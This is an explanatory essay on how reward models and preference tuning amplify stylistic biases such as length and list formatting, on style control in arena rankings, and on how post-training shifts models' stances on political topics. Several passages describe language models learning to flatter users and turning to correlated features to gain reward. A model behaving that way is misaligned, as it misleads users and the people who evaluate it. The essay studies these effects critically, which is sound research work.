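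Even a mild preference can have a large effect once a model optimises for it. Suppose that raters comparing otherwise equal answers pick the list 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a lead of

$$a = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.2 \text{ points}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Zhang and colleagues used for DPO, the odds of a list grow by a factor of $e^{a/\beta} \approx e^{2} \approx 7.4$. Lists rise from 20% to 65% of answers, as in the earlier example, even though these raters are close to indifferent and the earlier raters picked the list 73% of the time.

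*Iterative* DPO strengthens the effect by repeating the process. The model trains on one batch of pairs, writes new answers, which the reward model ranks, and trains again. If each newly tuned model becomes the next reference model, the penalty no longer keeps it close to the original model, and each round multiplies the odds of a list by the same factor. Three rounds would multiply the odds by about 400 and raise the share of lists from 20% to 99%. Real training usually stops well short of the exact solution, so these figures are an upper limit for this example.

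The experimental results were consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues started from a different version of Llama 3 8B, which used much less formatting, and trained it using the reward model biased towards both patterns. They compared a single run of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. The iterative model was about as biased as the single-run model after the first round, and considerably more biased after later rounds. Like iterative DPO, PPO scores the model's newest answers throughout training, and it too produced more bias than the single run of DPO.

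Length behaves similarly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2024 work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight tendency for chosen answers to be longer. It also describes models whose answers grew longer when trained on rubrics (lists of things a good answer should do) instead of a learned reward model. About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward including something. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy such criteria, regardless of whether anyone prefers long answers.

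In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each post-trained the same base model. Visitors to a website then compared the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Each agent received the votes on its own model and trained it further. Five of the ten models wrote longer answers afterwards. The median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 for the previously lowest-rated model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and fell from 519 to 305 for the model trained by GPT-6 Astra. The votes may not be responsible for all of these changes, because the agents chose their own data and methods and visitors asked different questions in the two rounds. But the shorter answers from GPT-6 Astra's model suggest that training on votes that favour length doesn't always make a model wordier.

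### Testing preference models with counterfactual pairs

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the right score for an unbiased judge. This standard is demanding, because a numbered list can be a better way to present a set of steps. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead test preference models (both reward models and language models acting as judges) by how well they agree with people.

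They studied five features:

- *length*, meaning extra words that add little information;
- *structure*, meaning lists in place of prose;
- *jargon*, meaning technical terms the answer doesn't need;
- *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement with the user;
- *vagueness*, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones.

Some of these don't count as style under the editing test. Making a specific recommendation vague can change what an answer recommends, and agreeing with the user can change what it endorses.

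For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite one answer to each, strengthening only that feature. The result is a *counterfactual pair*, two answers that ideally differ only in that feature. The version with less of the feature was also a rewrite, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

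Two measures compare a preference model's choices with theirs. Write $y_i$ for the weaker version of answer $i$, $y'_i$ for the stronger one, and $h_i$ for the human verdict, which is 1 if the majority preferred $y'_i$ and 0 otherwise. With $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y'_i) > r(x_i,y_i)\big], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y'_i) > r(x_i,y_i)\big] - h_i\Big|.$$

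Skew is how often the model picks the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. A feature can have high skew but low miscalibration. For example, the preference models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues would count as a severe bias. But people picked it about as often, and structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five features, at about 13% for reward models. For vagueness and jargon, reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across all five features.

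A model can pick the sycophantic version as often as people do and still disagree with them on many individual pairs. If a model and a group of people each picked it half the time, but independently, they would disagree on half of the pairs. Reward models had about the same skew on sycophancy as people but still disagreed with them 40.6% of the time. Part of that disagreement must come from noise in the human verdicts, since the majority verdict of three people can easily change when three others judge the same pair. Language models acting as judges differed more clearly from people, picking the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

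Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four of their reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a small preference compared with the reward models'. On the counterfactual pairs, the five features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with reward-model choices (+0.36). The reward models seem to have learned strong preferences from weak patterns in their data, before any language model was trained against them.

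### Correcting a reward model

The same researchers tried to remove the biases with more counterfactual data. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and some ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

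Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. The reward models already favoured structure about as much as people did, and favoured sycophancy somewhat less than people did. Every added pair penalises the feature, so the method can only lower a preference, even one already at the human level. Increases of four or five points are also too small to be sure of with only 100 human-judged pairs per feature.

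Zhang and colleagues tried two other corrections for bold and lists. The first, deleting every pair that contained either pattern, removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse overall. The second gives the reward model two outputs that add up to the score. Training pushes one output to correlate with the number of bold or list items and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and developers then use only the uncorrelated output as the reward. This reduced the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss on RewardBench.

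Correcting one bias can make another worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, but not format bias, and found that its preference for lists had risen from 68.5% to 84%. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this as a general risk, because reward models tend to rely on several correlated features, and a language model that can no longer gain reward through one of them can turn to the others.

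For this reason, it helps to test a corrected model on real choices as well as on artificial pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds such a test from about 140,000 Arena comparisons, keeping cases where stylistic cues favor one response but the human preferred the other. A reward model that relies on the cues will get these cases wrong.

### Scale

More training data may reduce some of the reliance on style without any special correction. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. The answer with more net votes counted as the chosen one.

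The researchers measured how strongly a model's choices correlated with which answer was longer and which had more Markdown formatting. Both correlations tended to fall as the data and the models grew. But they stayed higher than the same correlations for human votes, so even the better models relied on style more than the voters did.

Very early in training, a model got 82% of pairs right when the longer answer was the chosen one, but 57% when the shorter answer was. Its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was chosen then rose slowly. This suggests that the model first learns "longer is better", an easy rule that fits most pairs, and needs many exceptions before it learns the preferences that length only approximates.

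The same effect appeared when Wang and colleagues used the preference models to pick the best of 256 answers that a language model generated for each prompt. The picked answers got shorter as the preference models were trained on more data, and the largest preference model picked shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one. However, forum posts differ from chatbot answers, and most preference datasets are far smaller than 15 million pairs. In that range, the easy rule may still dominate.

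### Style control

Style control, the statistical alternative to matched answers, usually works by adding style terms to the Bradley-Terry model. Give each language model a strength $q$, and let $z_f$ be the difference between the two answers on a style feature $f$, such as length or the number of list items. Then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(q_A - q_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, z_f\Big).$$

The coefficient $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. Analysts estimate all the strengths and coefficients together by logistic regression on the votes, then rank the models by $q$ alone. The ranking estimates how people would vote if the two answers had the same measured style. Arena's version divides each difference by the total, as $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, and scales the result so that one unit is one standard deviation.

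For example, suppose that models A and B meet 200 times. In 100 of these contests only A's answer is a list, and A wins 70. In the other 100 neither answer is a list, and A wins 50. Overall, A wins 60% of the votes, which on the scale that leaderboards use is a lead of about 70 points. Now let $z = 1$ when only A uses a list and $z = 0$ otherwise. In the contests without lists,

$$\sigma(q_A - q_B) = 0.5, \quad\text{so}\quad q_A - q_B = 0.$$

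In the contests with a list,

$$\sigma(q_A - q_B + \gamma) = 0.7, \quad\text{so}\quad \gamma = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

The adjusted ranking puts the two models level and attributes A's whole lead to its lists. The method needs variation of this kind because, if A had used a list in every contest and B in none, no calculation could separate a preference for A from a preference for lists.

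*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses an earlier form of the idea. It fits a regression to an automatic judge's choices, then predicts what the judge would have chosen if the responses had been equally long. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which may be because automatic judges favour length more than people do. Later that year, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied style control to Chatbot Arena, with length and Markdown as the features, and the ranking changed. Style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

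Two studies from autumn 2026 give newer coefficients. In RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues estimated them separately for the votes before and after the second round of training. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses about 137,000 French-language votes, covering 116 models, from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The table shows the coefficients as changes in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. An asterisk marks estimates not distinguishable from zero in that study.

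| Feature | Arena leaderboard, 2024 | RSI Arena, first votes | RSI Arena, second votes | Compar:IA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +28% | +18%* | +48% | +8% |
| List items | +3% | +34% | +25% | +2%* |
| Headings | +2% | −1%* | +12%* | +7% |
| Bold text | +2% | +25% | −1%* | +11% |

The French study scales the differences in another way and adjusts for more features, so only the order within its column can be compared with the others. That order varies between studies. Arena found in 2024 that length mattered most and Markdown was secondary, but in the first RSI Arena votes, bold text and lists had larger coefficients than length. The RSI Arena estimates come from only 795 votes and have wide margins of error.

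The French data also show how much a coefficient depends on which other features are in the model. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when it was the only style feature, 19% when Zilinskas and colleagues added other formatting, and 11% when they also added length and language measures. Longer answers tend to have more bold text and more lists, so the regression splits their shared association with winning among these features. Vocabulary variety, which isn't a formatting feature, had the largest stable coefficient, at 17% higher odds.

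Tone can be added to the regression in the same way. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and a five-step sentiment rating from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes an arena that adjusts for loading time as well as length and Markdown, so the method can also handle influences that aren't in the text.

### Limits of the adjustment

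A style-controlled ranking still reflects more than substance, because the regression adjusts only for measured features and leaves everything else in $q$. If voters like a model's flattery or agree with its politics, and the regression includes neither, those preferences still raise the model's $q$.

The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality, because a measured style feature can stand in for quality. In the worked example, suppose that A wrote a list whenever it had found several good points to make, and that voters cared only about the points. The votes and the result would be the same, but the adjustment would wrongly attribute A's real advantage to style. Arena warns that positive tone, too, may simply accompany better answers.

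Length is more likely than formatting or tone to reflect an answer's substance. In the French arena, a one-standard-deviation difference in length went with 45% higher odds of winning when answers were shorter than the median, but only 6% when they were longer. This would make sense if very short answers leave out things people need. In RSI Arena, the model whose median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 also narrowed its gap to NVIDIA's tuned version of the base model from 207 points to 35, even after adjustment for length and formatting. Its answers probably got better as well as longer, although the adjustment may not have fully accounted for how much people disliked the very short ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two methods for suppressing a reward model's preference for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the error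 rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting a ranking for style brings it closer to models' measured abilities. Adjusting for the full set of features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the arena's public leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. But for the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 for the formatting-adjusted ranking and 0.64 for the fully adjusted one. Adjusting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation with the six other benchmarks, though none of those differences was clearly distinguishable from chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, and say that only an experiment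 that varies presentation while holding content fixed could separate a bias from a sign of quality.

Style control can also attribute the effect of a value to style. If answers that support a car ban are more often lists, and voters support the ban, a regression that omits stance will attribute some of that support to the list format. This could matter most on political questions. In the French data, the association between bold text and winning was larger for politics and government than for any other topic, at 64% per standard deviation compared with 22% overall. The estimates for individual topics are imprecise, and the study did not measure stance, so it is unknown whether answers with more bold text also took different positions.

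### Value-laden features in preference data

Answers in a preference pair can differ in hundreds of ways, so it's rarely clear from a choice why someone made it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that the standard Bradley-Terry approach treats all these differences as equally plausible causes. Their top-down method has a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option, condenses the reasons into a few named dimensions, and fits people's preferences to those. Movva and colleagues' *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) works from the bottom up, labelling features found in datasets that people have already judged. Either method can include both stylistic and value-laden features in the same analysis, which Markdown counts can't do.

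For moral dilemmas, films and wines, ten to fifteen named dimensions captured roughly 14% to 17% of the variation between options in the model's representation of them, but for chatbot answers, fifteen dimensions captured only 6%. Describing chatbot preferences with a handful of plain-language features therefore probably leaves out most of the ways the answers differ.

A related method examines the reward model's internal activity. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a network to split that activity into many separate features, and GPT-4o to describe each one from the texts that activate it. Among the features associated with human preference, one responded to structured, analytical content and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. A reward model can evidently represent and reward both kinds of feature. However, these are selected examples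 with machine-written labels, and they don't show how much each kind contributes to the scores.

Surface features alone can separate chosen from rejected answers in some data but not in others. *UNMASK* (2026) searched automatically for such features in the six parts of RewardBench 2, a later test for reward models. In one part, length and formatting were the dominant features, but they were associated with the rejected answers. In another, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features significantly distinguished chosen from rejected answers. The paper notes that the search may have missed features it could not express, and a difference in values could well be one of them.

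A value-laden feature can appear in a preference dataset without distinguishing chosen answers from rejected ones. Features that both answers share cancel out, so what preference tuning can teach a model about values depends on the value gap, which is how much the chosen and rejected answers differ in the values they express.

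## When a model's positions on contested questions change

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the positions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages of post-training and then tested the effect of a larger value gap. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of each opinion in the training data and the order of the training methods. Both studies suggest that the data matter more than the name of the stage. Their comparisons between training methods are less reliable, because neither study used the same learning rate for all its methods.

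### Measuring a change of stance

Bhatia and colleagues took their questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts about values from people in 75 countries. They rewrote the prompts as questions, grouped them by subject, and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate action, the death penalty and religion. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to each of the 550 questions. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. The researchers used GPT-4o's probabilities for the three labels, so an ambiguous answer could count as 0.6 neutral and 0.4 support.

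Averaging over a topic's answers gives $v_t(T)_s$, the share of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at checkpoint $t$. *Drift magnitude* is the change in this share between the start $t$ and the end $t'$ of a training stage:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s.$$

*Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest value it reaches. A share that never moves is within that interval from the start, so a low drift time is evidence of a fast change only when the magnitude is large.

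The labels seem fairly dependable. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers. "Support" refers to the topic rather than the question, so answering "yes" to a question about stopping immigration counts as opposing immigration. The meaning is clear enough for abortion or the death penalty, but less clear for questions about race, where the judge received only the word "racism" as the topic.

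### Stances after instruction tuning

The researchers instruction-tuned base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two public datasets. They used about 256,000 examples from WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and about 47,000 from Alpaca, which contains short tasks answered by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09 (9% of the run, or about 540 steps at the study's batch size). The change may have come even sooner, because the researchers saved a WildChat checkpoint only every 500 steps. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's neutral share by only 0.01 and its support by 0.15.

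They then looked for training examples that resembled the test questions and had GPT-4o judge those too. In WildChat, 72.3% of them were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Each model had moved towards the mix of positions in its own training examples, as expected from the SFT objective. The datasets' creators wanted to teach general instruction-following, so these positions were probably a by-product. Most of the neutral WildChat answers in a sample were refusals, so some of the rise in neutrality came from more refusals.

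Comparing WildChat with Alpaca can't show that the mix of stances alone caused the difference, because the datasets also differ in size and in the kinds of requests they contain. The baseline is also uncertain, because part of the measured change may come from the base model learning to answer at all.

### Preference tuning on standard data

Bhatia and colleagues further trained the instruction-tuned checkpoints with PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which resembles DPO but uses no reference model. They trained on UltraFeedback and on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They concluded that preference tuning causes "minimal to no value drift", but their results for UltraFeedback are more mixed.

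| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| | Oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| | Oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

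Support for climate action rose by 0.27 under SimPO and 0.20 under PPO, which is too much to call "minimal", though the word fits the changes on abortion under PPO. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, more than the 0.15 from instruction tuning on Alpaca. With 50 questions per topic, the standard error of a share can be as high as about 0.07, so chance could explain many of the smaller changes but probably not the largest. The neutral share fell in all nine combinations of topic and method, which suggests a general shift away from neutrality.

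Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the small value gap in the data. For each relevant pair, they measured the distance between the stance probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and for most pairs it was close to zero. They think most of the remaining differences between the answers are in style, but they do not report measuring these.

This explanation is sound as far as it goes, but a histogram of distances shows only how far apart the answers are. It doesn't show which side tends to win. Suppose that 1,000 pairs concern immigration, that both answers take the same side in 900 of them, and that the supportive answer wins 80 of the other 100. Most of the distances would be zero. But the 900 matching pairs carry no information about support, so if stance were the only feature that mattered, the Bradley-Terry estimate would come from the other 100 pairs alone:

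$$b = \ln\frac{80}{20} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

That is a strong preference. The rarity of disagreement slows the learning of it but doesn't change its direction or its eventual size.

The share of neutral answers could also fall even if raters don't prefer any position. If raters favour full answers over refusals, and many neutral answers are refusals, training will reduce that share. The results in the table are consistent with this explanation, but the study did not test it.

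### Pairs that take opposite sides

To see whether the data or the algorithms limited the change, the researchers built a dataset with a large value gap between the chosen and rejected answers. They took 9,453 UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF prompts on the 11 topics. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered each prompt twice, once with instructions to strongly support the topic and once with instructions to oppose it. One version of the dataset always labeled the supportive answer as chosen, and the other reversed the labels.

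The next table gives the change in the favoured stance for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 after instruction tuning on WildChat.

| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
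| | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

Preference tuning can change a model's positions when the two responses in each pair take different sides. Under DPO, reversing the labels moved the same model to opposite positions on abortion. However, the synthetic data gave the model far more training on these questions as well as widening the value gap, because every pair was about one of the 11 topics, whereas UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF are general collections. Oddly, training with DPO on pairs that favoured opposing racism raised opposition by 0.15 but support by 0.18, which may reflect the unclear topic label.

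Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards and moves the model only partway towards one it doesn't. Their example is immigration, where they report 0.46 as a change in support, but their full results show that opposition rose by that amount. On five of the 11 topics, opposition rose by more than 0.5 and so must have become the majority stance, which means "partway" is accurate for only some topics.

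They explain the pattern by saying that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference model already finds the preferred answer likely. The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so both scores $s_\theta$ are zero. The weight $\sigma(0)$ is then one half for every pair, however unlikely the preferred answer was. A simpler explanation is that the same increase in odds raises a stance's share less when the stance starts out rare. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by 20, a share of 30% rises to 90%, but a share of 2% rises only to 29%.

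### What β does in DPO

The DPO formula implies that a larger $\beta$ normally keeps the model closer to the reference model, because a lead of one point multiplies the odds of a feature by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Bhatia and colleagues write that larger values allow bigger changes in DPO, although they describe the corresponding setting in PPO as keeping the model closer to the reference when it is larger.

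They report that runs with several values of $\beta$ confirmed their statement. A short run could produce this result, because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient and a larger value can therefore mean larger early steps. But Adam, the optimiser they used for SFT and PPO, largely cancels such constant factors. Unless the runs stopped far from the exact solution, the statement is probably a slip.

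### Why the three methods differed

SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and asks for a margin $\gamma$ between them:

$$\ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big).$$

Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's modest effect to its margin, $\gamma$, arguing that the training signal fades once the model has met it. But when the gap equals $\gamma$, the pair still has a weight of one half, the same weight DPO gives every pair at the start of training. The margin therefore keeps the signal strong for longer than it would be without one. The researchers also found that changing $\gamma$ made little difference, which is further reason to look for another explanation.

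The learning rate is a more likely cause. It was $10^{-5}$ for DPO and $5\times10^{-7}$ for PPO and SimPO, so DPO could change the model's parameters about 20 times as much at each step. The study followed published recommendations for each method. That is reasonable for choosing a training recipe, but the results then compare three recipes, and the difference between DPO and SimPO may have little to do with their loss functions.

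The researchers suggest that PPO largely preserves a model's positions because it penalises divergence from the reference model, and they found larger changes when they weakened the penalty. Yet with the same penalty, PPO changed a model's positions substantially when instruction tuning had used Alpaca instead of WildChat. In that setting, preference pairs that favoured opposition raised it by 0.42 on climate action, 0.50 on religion and 0.54 on economic and social policy, and PPO had a larger effect than DPO on eight of the 11 topics. The paper gives identical magnitudes for Llama and Qwen here, so one set is presumably a misprint, but at least one of the models seems to have changed this much. The claim that PPO preserves the positions set by SFT therefore holds for the WildChat models but not in general.

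PPO learns only from answers that the model writes. The WildChat model was neutral on abortion in at least 85% of its answers, so it rarely wrote an opposing answer for PPO to reinforce. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model supported climate action at least 40% of the time, and PPO on pairs favouring support raised its support by only 0.05.

### Mixing the opinions of two groups

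Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic data always favoured one side. Real data usually contain both sides in unequal amounts, and Liu and colleagues studied what a model learns from such a mix. They used OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US surveys by the Pew Research Center, and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions where the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

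Liu and colleagues trained on half of the questions, each in 25 rewordings, and used the other half to test whether a preference carried over to new questions. For each pair of groups, they built 11 corpora in which the share of answers from one group, $p$, rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained 7- or 8-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, by DPO then GRPO, or by GRPO then DPO. Every stage before the last used a balanced corpus.

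If $n_1$ of the model's answers match group 1's most common answer and $n_2$ match group 2's, the *agreement score* is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}.$$

The *amplification score* is how much further the model's rate of agreement with a group lies from 0.5 than $p$ does, on the same side. For example, a model that agrees with Democrats 85% of the time after training on 70% Democratic answers ($p = 0.7$) has an amplification score of 15 points. The averages below, calculated from the study's results, cover the three models and three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 25 points.

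| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions covered in training, SFT and the paths that ended in DPO amplified the imbalance most. On new questions, the models still moved toward the side the corpus favored, but by less than the corpus's imbalance. The models also amplified the imbalance on covered questions much less when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing.

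For SFT, much of the amplification probably comes from the scoring. A model that fits a 70% Democratic corpus perfectly gives the Democratic answer a probability of 70%, but Liu and colleagues recorded only the most probable answer, which would be the Democratic one every time. Consistent with this, the SFT models' confidence was close to its maximum for one-sided corpora and very low for balanced ones, so the probabilities did follow the mix.

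The researchers tried to rule this out with a second score that compares the model's full distribution of answers with each group's. On this score, amplification shrank, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. The second score has a similar weakness, because the training data contained only each group's most common answer. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans answer "yes" to a question. A model that reproduces a 70% Democratic corpus says "yes" 70% of the time, more often than Democrats do. The score would then be 1.0, the maximum, even though the model had copied its training data exactly.

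DPO, by contrast, should amplify the majority opinion in its data, for the same reason that it magnifies a slight preference for lists. With the study's value of $\beta = 0.1$, a corpus split 60 to 40 multiplies the odds of the majority opinion by about 58, which raises an even chance to 98%. Across many sampled answers, an SFT model would reproduce the mix of opinions in its data, whereas a DPO model would give almost only the majority opinion.

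GRPO should in principle go further still, because always giving the majority answer earns the highest average reward, and Liu and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the reference model. In practice, learning often stopped early. GRPO learns by comparing eight sampled answers, so identical answers give it nothing to learn from. DPO had already made the models confident, even on a balanced corpus, which may be why GRPO changed them so little afterwards. The low amplification when GRPO followed DPO is therefore partly due to a failure to learn, and does not show that the model represented both groups more faithfully.

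### Undoing a learned preference

Liu and colleagues also took 11 SFT checkpoints of Llama 3.1, whose answers ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic, and trained each one further on every mix. After this second round of SFT, the checkpoints' original preferences made almost no difference, and all 11 models agreed equally with the two parties when the new corpus was between 40% and 60% Democratic.

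DPO on a balanced corpus changed the checkpoints' political positions only slightly. The fully Republican checkpoint became neutral when about 70% of the answers were Democratic, and the most Democratic one began to lean Republican when the Republican share rose from 60% to 70%.

The objectives explain this contrast. The SFT loss contains no reference model, so its best solution depends only on the new data. The DPO solution multiplies the old odds by a factor that is exactly one when each side wins half of the pairs. To cancel odds of 1,000 to 1 with $\beta = 0.1$, the other side has to win 67% of the pairs, close to what the study found. SFT also had an advantage because its learning rate was 40 times that of DPO. But DPO did reverse preferences when the data were lopsided enough, so its lower learning rate can't be the main reason it preserved them on balanced data.

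GRPO could not move the fully Republican checkpoint at all, even when it rewarded only Democratic answers. If the model gives a Democratic answer once in 1,000 tries, fewer than 1% of eight-sample groups will contain one. This bears on Bhatia and colleagues' account of PPO, because reinforcement learning can leave a model's positions in place without any penalty for changing them. It does so when the model never produces a different answer.

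A model can also retain an old preference after training gives it a new one. Liu and colleagues took checkpoints whose answers had changed from Republican to Democratic and undid half of the parameter change from the last training stage. When that stage was DPO, 94% of the Democratic answers reverted to Republican, compared with 38% when it was a second round of SFT. Two models with the same positions today may therefore behave differently after further training, depending on how each was trained before.

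### What an option number leaves out

In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, an answer is just the number of an option. It has no length, tone or layout, so style can't affect the agreement score in the way it might affect a judge reading an essay. For the same reason, the scores are weak evidence of how a model behaves in free text, where it can hedge, change the subject or give both sides.

Removing the prose also introduced a new confound. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, so that each number stood for the opposite answer, the effect of the training mix usually reversed too. The models had largely learned which number to give to each question, since a model that had learned an opinion would have switched numbers to keep the same answer. The effect of the mix was also weaker when letters replaced the numbers. Option order affected ordinary instruction-tuned models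 as well. Their answers under the reversed order differed from those under other versions of the prompt about half the time.

This problem weakens the claims about values more than the findings about training methods. The DPO formula applies to any choice between two answers, whether the model has learned an opinion or just which digit to output. But the study is weak evidence that a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would argue for Democratic positions in conversation.

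### Transfer through unrelated answers

In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether a preference can pass from one model to another through data that contain no opinions. They chose pairs of Llama 3.1 checkpoints that leaned towards opposite groups and had each checkpoint answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school maths. They then trained smaller models to reproduce these answers, which is called *distillation*.

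The students of opposing teachers differed slightly, in the same direction as their teachers. On the covered questions, the average gap between teachers was 62.8 points. Between their students it was 5.6 points for OLMo 2, 3.6 for Llama 3.2 and 1.5 for Qwen3. Gaps this small could easily be noise in any single run, since agreement scores in the main experiments typically varied by 1 to 8 points between random seeds. But the average gap was positive for every training path, dataset, pair of groups and student, and this consistency is evidence that the students did differ.

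Some of what transferred could be a habit of choosing certain numbers, especially on the common-sense test, where the options were numbered and opposing teachers chose "1" at very different rates. The effect also appeared with lettered options and with written solutions to maths problems, so numbering can't explain all of it. Developers who take demonstrations from an existing assistant may therefore pass on a little of what it favours, even if they leave out every contested topic.

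### Stage, algorithm and data

In both studies, SFT changed the model's positions early and strongly, which contradicts the simple hypothesis that preference tuning sets a model's values. But DPO reversed those positions when enough of the preference pairs favored the opposite positions, so SFT does not fix them permanently.

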